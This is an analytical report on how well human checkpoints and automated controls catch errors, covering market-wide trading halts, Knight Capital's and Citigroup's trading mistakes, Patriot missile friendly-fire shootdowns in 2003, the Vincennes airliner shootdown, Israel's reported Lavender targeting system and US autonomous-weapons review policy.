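The MWCB Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect at the 7% and 13% thresholds. It noted that on 11 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell 6.07% without going on to 7%, and that on the four days with halts it fell well past 7% but stopped short of 13%. This is a weak test because the theory predicts that prices will move faster near a threshold, not that they will always reach it or stop there. The group also had only five days to study, because the index had not fallen by 6% on any other day since limit up-limit down began.

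China's experience is the best-known evidence for the effect. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on 4 and 7 January, the second time after less than half an hour, and the regulator suspended the rule after four trading days. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility.

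The Chinese thresholds were low and only two percentage points apart, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had reason to hurry. The US halts of October 1997 had similar faults, and many people later thought the halts might have added to the selling. The current US thresholds are higher and further apart, which should reduce the rush to sell. China's failure is therefore stronger evidence against its particular rule than against halts in general.

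South Korea has provided many more cases in 2026. Its *sidecar* rule pauses computerised "program trading" for five minutes when stock index futures move by at least 5% for a minute. Other investors can keep trading. *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) reports 49 sidecars on the main market by late September, compared with 26 in 2008, during the financial crisis.

On 28 and 29 July a sidecar paused program selling, but this was not enough to stop the sell-off, and prices kept falling until the whole market was halted. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, reports critics' complaints that investors rush to sell before the trigger and that orders pile up during the pause. One economist replied that the market had been overheated and a correction was inevitable. The number of sidecars doesn't show whether they help, because a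 volatile market would trigger more of them either way.

The Korean exchange made its tenth full trading halt of the year on 6 November, three minutes after the opening, when the main index was down more than 8% (The Korea Herald, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, 2026). Later that month, it used sidecars on two consecutive trading days (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026). US shares also fell sharply that month, but the S&P 500's 3.7% drop (Troise and Veiga, *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026*, 2026) was only about halfway to the first threshold for a market-wide halt.

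Hong Kong's mechanism is gentler than a halt. When a major stock moves too far from its price five minutes earlier, it can trade only within a fixed price range for the next five minutes. Investors can still sell, so they have less reason to rush, but they also get less of a pause.

### Which failures became rarer

The clearest improvement since 2010 is that fewer trades occur at absurd prices. Limit up-limit down prevents a $100 stock from trading at one cent, as long as the price band is right. The ban on stub quotes would have prevented many of these trades by itself, so the improvement isn't due to the halts alone. The bands have also introduced a new kind of failure, in which a wrong reference price halts stocks that would otherwise have traded normally.

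Sudden shortages of buyers have continued to occur, including in exchange-traded funds in 2015. Trading pauses can make a shortage less damaging for a single stock but worse for a fund whose price depends on hundreds of stocks.

It is much harder to tell whether the market-wide halts have made crashes rarer. The S&P 500 fell by 7% or more during the day only 16 times between 1962 and early 2021, or about once every four years. If such days came at random, about 7% of decades would pass without one. But they come in clusters, like the four in March 2020, so long quiet periods are more common than that and are even weaker evidence that the halts work.

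## Citigroup: trading warnings that could be clicked through

Exchange halts take effect only after bad orders have reached the market. The firms that send the orders also have *pre-trade controls*, which check an order's size and price before it leaves the firm. These include hard limits and warnings that traders can override. Citigroup's mistaken US$444 billion order of May 2022 triggered both within a few minutes, so the two can be compared.

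### Knight Capital and the market access rule

In November 2010, six months after the flash crash, the SEC adopted the *market access rule*. It requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that prevent erroneous orders and orders that exceed a preset amount of capital. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. The rule was in force by the end of 2011.

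On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of 45 minutes of faulty trading. According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had installed new code on its order router, the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, which still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A new type of order activated that function. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted how many shares had already traded, without retesting the old function, so the server kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

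Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent a group of staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled" (Power Peg was the old function). Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived, so they were hardly a human checkpoint.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not show the limit, raise an alarm or stop any orders, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers tried to fix the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated the old function on those servers too.

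The certification had not helped either. Knight's chief executive signed it in March 2012, after eight senior employees had signed supporting statements. Because of a drafting error, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, and the chief executive did not notice. All nine believed that the controls complied, but the SEC found that they did not. Knight did not have the automatic limits that the rule required, so its loss is poor evidence against them and better evidence that people can sign a certification without discovering that required controls are missing.

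The SEC thought a second technician could have prevented the loss by confirming that all eight servers had the new code. This seems plausible, because comparing servers is much easier than diagnosing a fault during trading.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend drill and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added a checklist item, but did not check whether its other systems could send wrong orders. The SEC criticised it for acting only to prevent the exact same problem.

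An automatic limit can still depend on a person if someone can switch it off. On 20 August 2013, Goldman Sachs mistakenly sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders to exchanges. Its systems blocked outgoing messages when there were too many, but the SEC found that an employee had lifted several of the blocks. According to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015), the employee believed the job carried the authority to do this, and nobody objected.

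### Citigroup's earlier incidents

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of large financial firms, describes three earlier incidents at Citigroup's London business in its penalty notice.

In May 2018 a client wanted to move a large shareholding from another bank. Citigroup was supposed to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two trades cancelled out. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff split the purchase in two and bought 2 million shares, with no limit on the price, before the closing auction ended. They did not notice until afterwards that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The purchase pushed up the share price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

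Citigroup responded by requiring traders to get a senior desk head's approval before sending orders with no price limit. It also programmed its trading software to check order sizes against each exchange's limits. Both changes suited the incident, but neither was meant to catch an order far larger than the trader intended.

In August 2020 Citigroup's internal auditors reported that managers of its European share trading did not monitor whether traders had good reasons for overriding soft blocks, including those in PTE, the order system involved in the 2022 error. The auditors warned that erroneous orders could get through and disrupt the market. In November they tested 31 controls on the Delta One desk, which trades baskets of shares to offset clients' positions. Twenty-eight of the controls were manual, and the auditors judged only 61% of all 31 to be effective.

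That same month, a Delta One trader closed a pop-up about price limits and sent the order. Traders on the desk often saw this pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. This time it appeared because a software update had wrongly applied clients' price limits to Citigroup's own trades. The trader realised that something was wrong only when the order took unusually long to complete. The loss was minor, but the incident looks like a real-world example of the cry-wolf effect.

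Another checkpoint failed because the traders it applied to did not know about it. Citigroup's rules required a committee to approve changes to a size limit in a system that gives clients automatic price quotes. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders changed the limit about 985 times without that approval, raising it in 31 cases.

Automatic controls failed too. In January 2021 engineers switched off a check that another system already performed, and a software bug switched off several others, including one that blocked duplicate orders. In May the router sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for half an hour, more than a million in all. Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alert because it would have come from one of the disabled controls. The exchange noticed the orders, and Citigroup's staff cancelled them by hand.

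### The morning of 2 May 2022

On a public holiday in Britain, a Delta One trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. A spreadsheet tool for building baskets of shares was unavailable, so the trader used PTE directly. PTE has one field for a basket's value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. At roughly $7,700 a unit, this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

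The trader did check the value before continuing. But the field that normally shows the value relied on an outside data feed. The feed was down, so PTE used −1 as the price of the index, and the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the correct value, but the trader did not check them.

At 8:56 the pop-up with 711 messages appeared. By the PRA's count, 65 were about hard blocks, which left 646 soft warnings. Reading all 711 would have taken 40 screens of 18 lines each. The most useful warning was a soft block for any basket worth more than $100 million, and this basket was worth more than 4,000 times that. But the warning relied on market data, and the missing data that had disabled the trader's own check disabled this warning too. It showed only that the total could not be found, and it was at the bottom of the list.

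The trader could have clicked "Cancel all" instead of "Override soft warnings". The final confirmation window correctly showed a total nearly 3,400 times the intended amount, but the trader accepted that too.

The orders then went to CitiSmart, the software that carries out trades, which began selling them gradually over the day. The FCA's notice makes it possible to follow the basket through each control:

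| Control | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value field in PTE | Trader's own check | Showed a wrong but expected number |
| Soft blocks | Overridable warning | Stopped nothing |
| Hard blocks on individual orders | Hard limit | Stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Final confirmation | Overridable warning | Stopped nothing |
| Entry to CitiSmart | Automatic | Rejected seven orders worth $7 billion |
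| Alerts about large orders | Human monitoring | Staff did not escalate any of the 284 |
| Suspensions during trading | Automatic, but staff could lift them | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |
| Second monitoring team | Human monitoring | Sent an email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled |
| Trader's look at a risk screen | Human | Led the trader to cancel the rest |

The 284 alerts appeared within six seconds. The team that normally watched for them, which had had one job vacant for a year, was on scheduled leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes earlier. The covering desk usually monitored clients' orders, not Citigroup's own. As European share prices fell, its staff called other trading desks and checked the news to find out why, although their own monitoring system showed the explanation. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts.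 When that team wrote to the covering desk and got no reply, it waited four hours before following up.

At 9:07 the trader opened a risk screen to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The screen should have shown that Citigroup stood to gain if shares rose, with an exposure of just over $1 billion. Instead it showed a growing exposure of $800 million in the opposite direction. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 9:10. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares had fallen by just over 4%.

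The FCA and the PRA give several totals for the order, mostly because they measure it at different stages. PTE passed on $196 billion, and $189 billion reached the selling algorithm after CitiSmart rejected seven orders. The FCA's figure of $255 billion for what the controls stopped before trading began combines the $248 billion that PTE blocked and the $7 billion that CitiSmart rejected. The few real differences are trivial, such as a one-day disagreement over when Citigroup later tightened one of its controls.

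### Hard limits did better, but a person stopped the trade

The hard limits stopped 56% of the basket by value, and the warnings stopped none of it. Automatic suspensions then held back 86% of what reached the algorithm. The covering desk could have lifted these suspensions, so they were not strictly hard limits. But if nobody acted, suspended orders stayed suspended, while orders that had only triggered an alert kept trading. The desk's inattention therefore did a lot of harm, but only through the orders that kept trading.

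Citigroup's soft blocks may have prevented many smaller mistakes, but its managers were in a poor position to know because they had not been monitoring overrides. This case does not show that warnings are useless. Regulators investigated this order because the warnings had failed, and when a trader reads a warning and corrects a mistaken order, there is no incident to investigate.

The pop-up was also a particularly bad warning because it mixed hard and soft blocks in one list and traders could dismiss it without scrolling. A single line with the total value might have worked better. However, the final confirmation showed a short, accurate summary and the trader still clicked "OK", which is evidence against relying on such a line. But the trader had just overridden hundreds of warnings, so this was not a fair test of a clear warning by itself.

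The hard limits also performed poorly, letting through orders worth $196 billion. They applied to each order separately and allowed up to $2 billion or 200 million shares. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but nobody had extended it to London. The FCA concluded that this limit would have cancelled the entire basket. So would another limit, which blocked any order for more than 95% of a share's average daily trading volume. London already had that limit, but only for orders that did not pass through CitiSmart's algorithms.

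A hard limit therefore depends on the people who set it. One of CitiSmart's automatic controls suspended an order when the share price moved too far. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the new threshold for two years, and on 2 May the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. This is a common problem with limits. A tight limit blocks good orders in unusual conditions, so people loosen it, and they have little reason to notice it is still loose after conditions return to normal.

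The strongest evidence for human checks is that the trader stopped the sale when two monitoring teams had not. The risk screen worked as an independent check because it showed what Citigroup had actually sold, not what the trader had typed. But the trader caught the error partly by luck, while looking for a colleague's mistake. The check also came 11 minutes after the orders went out, which was soon enough only because the algorithm was selling slowly. Less than 1% of the $189 billion had traded by the time the trader cancelled. Knight's staff also saw that something was wrong, but their router was sending orders as fast as it could.

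### What Citigroup changed

Citigroup tightened its automatic controls within two weeks:

- It cut the hard limit on each order in a basket from $2 billion to $250 million.
- It returned the price movement threshold to 5%.
- It added a $4 billion hard limit on the total value of a basket.
- It extended the 95% limit on trading volume to orders that go through the algorithms.

If a trader made the same mistake again, the third change alone would cancel the whole basket. The limit on each order would not be enough, because 349 orders of just under $250 million could still add up to about $87 billion. But the basket limit is nearly 70 times what the trader meant to sell. If a trader typed $580 million instead of $58 million, the basket would be well below that limit and might also pass the other hard limits, in which case catching the mistake would still depend on warnings and people.

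The PRA ordered an independent review in July 2022. The reviewer found that Citigroup had fixed the controls most relevant to the incident and had taken steps to prevent a similar one, but that it tested its systems one at a time and did not test how an order would move through all of them. A better test would enter a far too large basket in a copy of the whole chain to see which controls stopped it, much like a seeded error test. Such a test could have shown before 2022 that London had no basket limit.

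The regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million in 2024, and Citigroup did not dispute the FCA's findings. The PRA stressed that supervisors and Citigroup's own auditors had repeatedly warned the firm about its controls. Citigroup had fixed most of the problems its auditors identified by May 2022 and planned to fix the rest by the end of 2025. The incidents from 2018 to 2022 had different immediate causes, so a narrow definition of recurrence would count none of them as a repeat. But the PRA saw the same weaknesses in them, including poor alerts, insufficient monitoring and bad communication between desks.

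### Guidance for other firms

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU markets regulator, responded to the 2022 crash by reviewing pre-trade controls across the EU. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had these controls, but that they varied widely and were not always robust. The briefing itself is not binding, but it explains that existing EU rules require hard blocks, while soft blocks are only strongly recommended. A block does not count as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it. Traders should also not be able to get around a hard block by splitting an order into smaller pieces.

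ESMA also recommends that traders have to do more than click to override a soft block, such as re-entering the order details. This might have helped in May 2022, though the trader could have typed the number into the wrong field twice. Another suggestion is to alert monitoring staff when an order triggers many soft blocks. That would add a second person, but Citigroup's covering desk had already failed to act on 284 alerts.

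Britain's FCA judged in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that all ten trading firms it examined had adequate pre-trade controls. It relied largely on the firms' own assessments, documents and meetings, which are weaker evidence than a test with mistaken orders. At some firms, it was unclear who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff did not understand them well. At such firms, a temporary change like Citigroup's 15% threshold can easily become permanent.

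## Patriot missiles and autonomous weapons: human approval before firing

Citigroup's trader had 11 minutes to notice the mistake and cancel the order, but an air defence crew may have one minute or less and cannot undo a shootdown. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two allied aircraft, killing the three people in them. After the first shootdown, commanders required someone to release the launchers before a missile could fire. Ten days later, a battery shot down the second aircraft after an officer ordered the launchers' release.

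### How Patriot decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van with a small crew. Software classifies each object the radar detects, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an *anti-radiation missile*, which homes in on radar signals. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

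Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft share the sky with enemy missiles and the software can more easily confuse the two.

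When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance told units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to handle every step of an interception. Patriot seemed to do well, and the Army came to rely on automatic mode while cutting crews' training and experience. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing that said officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied".

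### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent it an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no answer. They fired in self-defence and killed both men on board.

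The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry, which found eight groups of contributory factors. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot battery lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the battery's crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, rather than just the few kinds that Iraq might use, and were broad enough that a descending Tornado met them.

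A human checkpoint was already in place, but the crew had almost nothing to check the software's classification against. The missing IFF reply seemed to confirm it, but the software had already counted that missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile. The crew also had no training in spotting false alarms. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The British inquiry estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The two may have measured from different starting points. The difference matters because the inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

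US Central Command found no negligence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that its investigators blamed the failed IFF and concluded that the crew had fired within the rules, in "perceived self-defense". The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among the causes.

### Launchers on standby

After the Tornado was shot down, batteries put their launchers on standby. The software stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before each engagement. This seems a sensible reform because the system holds fire unless someone acts, just as Citigroup's suspended orders stayed suspended until someone lifted the suspension.

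On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier over central Iraq. By Hawley's account and Central Command's findings, the second shootdown went roughly like this:

1. A Patriot battery detected what appeared to be a ballistic missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also designated it a missile. No missile existed. Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, explains that when Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create such "ghost tracks".
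2. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front reported a missile too, and judged that it was the target.
3. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."
4. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
5. The interceptor used its own seeker to look for the missile, found one of the F/A-18s and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

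Hawley believes that the officer only wanted to prepare the launchers, and either did not know or forgot that the software would fire as soon as they were ready. But Central Command wrote in its summary that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Hawley's team studied the inquiry documents, and his version explains how the order worked, but he published it 14 years later and the full inquiry reports are classified.

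The extra step failed in both accounts, because the officer either decided to fire, repeating the software's mistake, or approved firing without realising it. Under the standby order, a single action both prepared the launchers and allowed them to fire. Switching the batteries to semi-automatic mode would have separated the two, but it would also have slowed firing, and crews might not have had the time against a real missile.

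Central Command found that the reports from both batteries made operators there and at the command centre "increasingly confident". But if the radars were interfering with each other, the reports were not independent, so their agreement was weak evidence that the missile was real.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Trusting the software might have been the right policy in a different war. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the 30 days of fighting, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. Patriot hit at least eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth, and the board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success.

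If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms over 41,000 flights. Alongside nine real alarms, nearly a third of the total would be false. If the enemy had fired 1,000 missiles, those four would be fewer than one in 200 alarms. A crew trained to expect 1,000 missiles would therefore trust the alarms far too much in a war with only nine. In the actual war, two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

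The board called for "more operator involvement and control", supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted the military to fix the encrypted IFF mode, which had performed badly in many exercises before the war, and to set up safe return corridors for aircraft. Both measures reduce the number of false alarms that reach the crew. They would also help prevent friendly aircraft from firing on Patriot batteries, which no check on launchers can do. Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt.

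### Why there was no third shootdown in 2003

After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement. Patriots shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war.

But there were no more Patriot launches, so this does not show that firing decisions had become safer. Hawley writes that the new rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. The rule thus worked by strictly limiting the battery's ability to fire. By luck, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the delay never let one through. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

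### Attempts to fix training and staffing

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team advised the Army to rethink what it left to the software and to develop crews with much more expertise.

In 2006 the Army tested two changes: upgraded software to address the problems of 2003, and a new battalion-level fire coordination centre, where people with a wider view of the airspace, rather than two people in a van, would decide when to fire. The test was about as close as the Army could get to a seeded error test of its reforms. According to Hawley, crews completed their training events without reaching the required standard, and during the test friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were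 still "all-too-frequent".

The crews were so badly prepared that the test could not show whether the new software and the new centre would help well-prepared ones. The Army's evaluators concluded that operators needed more skill to use the upgraded system than the Army's training standard provided. But the formal request to release the software left out most of these problems.

By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had accepted that the system is sometimes wrong. It had added oversight to firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught operators to question the software's classifications. But training was not much longer, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when a test did not follow the script. The rules had long required "positive human control",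 which in Hawley's experience could mean little more than a "warm body" at the controls.

Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he is not a neutral judge of whether it acted on his warning. He also gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether errors in tests have become rarer. However, he watched the tests, and he credits the Army for the changes it made.

Ding doubts that better crews were ever the main answer, because even experienced operators would have had very little time or information to overrule the software. Ding blames the way the military buys software, in which contractors get feedback from operators only when the design is nearly finished and too expensive to change. After 2003 the Army upgraded the software and displays, but it kept buying in much the same way. Hawley also criticises the buying process, and both arguments imply that adding an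 approval step to a finished system is the weakest available repair.

### Three F-15s over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, early in the US war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. It is unclear whether this was a recurrence, because accounts differ on what shot the jets down. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who believed that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. According to MEAWW's *Trump reveals US Patriot missiles downed 3 American F-15 jets over Kuwait*, President Trump later told reporters that the Kuwaitis had used Patriots.

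If Trump was right, Kuwaiti Patriot crews shot down more allied aircraft in one morning than Patriots did in the whole 2003 war, though the crews' training and rules may differ from those of the US Army. If a fighter pilot fired instead, the incident has no bearing on Patriot's reforms, but it shows that people also misidentify aircraft without automation.

### A crew that misread correct data

On 3 July 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought the airliner was an Iranian fighter descending towards the ship, although the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that it was climbing.

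Ding traces part of the error to the display, which gave an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. Operators had to work that out in combat by comparing readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer, RCA, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator of climb or descent. Another possible explanation is that Aegis reassigned the airliner's track number to a US Navy plane that was landing, so the crew asked for the airliner's altitude and got the Navy plane's.

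The Navy had tested Aegis crews before the accident, but government auditors found that the crews could often predict the timing, direction and type of the test threats. Like Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS, the Navy's tests measured how well people respond to a problem they expect.

### Legal review of new weapons

Two kinds of review are now supposed to catch dangerous weapons before anyone uses them. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions established the older one. It requires a country that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

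The treaty sets no review procedure, so each country designs its own. Reviewers usually ask first whether a treaty bans the weapon. They then ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering, whether its users can aim it at a military target and limit its effects, and whether its use needs restrictions. For an autonomous weapon, the answer to the question about aiming depends on test data, such as how often the software mistakes an airliner for a missile.

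Article 36 has no waiver, but it binds only countries that have joined the protocol. The United States has not joined, though the Pentagon requires legal reviews under its own rules. No international body checks the reviews, and countries need not publish them or disclose how many weapons they have refused. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often reviews approve weapons, let alone how often they catch problems.

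Even a careful legal review would probably have approved Patriot, because the law of war protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded but does not forbid a weapon because its users sometimes shoot down friendly aircraft.

### Senior review under Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy fits the problem better than a rule requiring human approval for every shot. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment by deciding where, when and against what to switch on an autonomous weapon. The directive therefore does not require a person to approve every shot, though people often think it does.

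Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff consider whether the design allows enough human judgement and limits the consequences of a failure, and whether the plans for testing are adequate. Before the military fields the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the three officials review test results, training, the operators' controls and a final legal review.

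Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- weapons that operators supervise and that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they do not target people
- weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment

The 2023 revision extended the exemption for defensive weapons to those that protect uncrewed vehicles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review.

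*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists Patriot among the systems that have had autonomous functions for decades. Patriot appears to fall under the exemption for defensive weapons, so the senior review would not cover the type of weapon involved in the best-documented American failure of this kind. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements, including realistic tests and controls that trained operators can readily understand. A command to get ready that also fires the missile would be hard to reconcile with those requirements.

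Human approval also determines whether a weapon needs senior review. If software proposes a target and a person selects it, the directive treats the weapon as semi-autonomous and exempts it from that review, however quickly the person makes the selection. The directive does not measure how well this approval works.

Outsiders know very little about how strict the senior review is. In November 2023 a Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. Congress has since passed two laws that should help it oversee the reviews. The first, from December 2024, requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of such weapons, and the second, from a year later, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers. Neither law requires the Pentagon to tell the public what it has refused.

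ARI wants earlier independent review, with certification before the government awards a contract, because by the time the military fields a weapon, "the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed". Patriot's history supports this. In 2003, commanders could put the launchers on standby within days, but they could not give the crew better information about what was in the air.

### Twenty seconds per target

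Software can also propose targets well before anyone fires. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six anonymous intelligence officers told him that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war, and that a check of a few hundred had found it right about 90% of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and called his role "a stamp of approval".

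The Israeli military denied this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. How many errors the check could catch depends on what the reviewer looks for. Reviewers who only confirm that the target is a man will catch only wrongly marked women. If the system wrongly marks 10% of the people on the list, and one in ten of those is a woman, reviewers catch 10% of the errors, and about 9% of the people they approve are still wrongly marked.

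The military says its rules require another analyst to have already examined the same person using separate information. If they did, a twenty-second review would be less alarming. Both accounts could be partly accurate, because the officers described what they did, while the military mostly described what its analysts were supposed to do. Logs of how long analysts spent, what they opened and how many targets they rejected would help show how targets were checked, and a test with planted errors would help more, but neither is public.

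### An experiment on automation bias in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people respond to a machine's advice in a military task. They surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 9,000 adults in nine countries. Horowitz worked at the Pentagon on the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09.

Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Some then saw a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. The researchers also varied how competent the adviser supposedly was. Comparing the human adviser with the AI helped separate automation bias from an ordinary willingness to take advice.

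People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and the adviser's described competence also affected how people responded to the advice.

If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could leave operators with about the most dangerous level of knowledge, confident enough to rely on the system but unable to see when it is wrong. That would fit Hawley's complaint about Patriot training. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, with no lives at stake and no officer telling them to trust the software. Soldiers also learn about one particular system, and general knowledge about AI may be a poor substitute for knowledge of that system.

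### Responsibility for a decision made in a minute

Some people would defend human approval even if it did not reduce errors. The law of war requires somebody to judge whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. If that person acts criminally, a court can try them, which it cannot do to software. On this view, an army that lets machines choose targets may kill unlawfully with nobody answerable, whereas a named approver can be held responsible.

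One objection to human approval is that a hurried approver takes the blame without having had control. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who ordered the launchers to ready, because he did not stop the engagement after the launch. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command eventually announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, an Air Force veteran, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the operators responsible.

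Investigators can easily focus on the people closest to the decision to fire. By Ding's count, the Navy's 153-page official report on the *Vincennes* mentions the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, which developed Aegis. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts examine the Iran Air and Patriot cases alongside two later airliner shootdowns, over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020, and question how much control the operators of air defence systems have.

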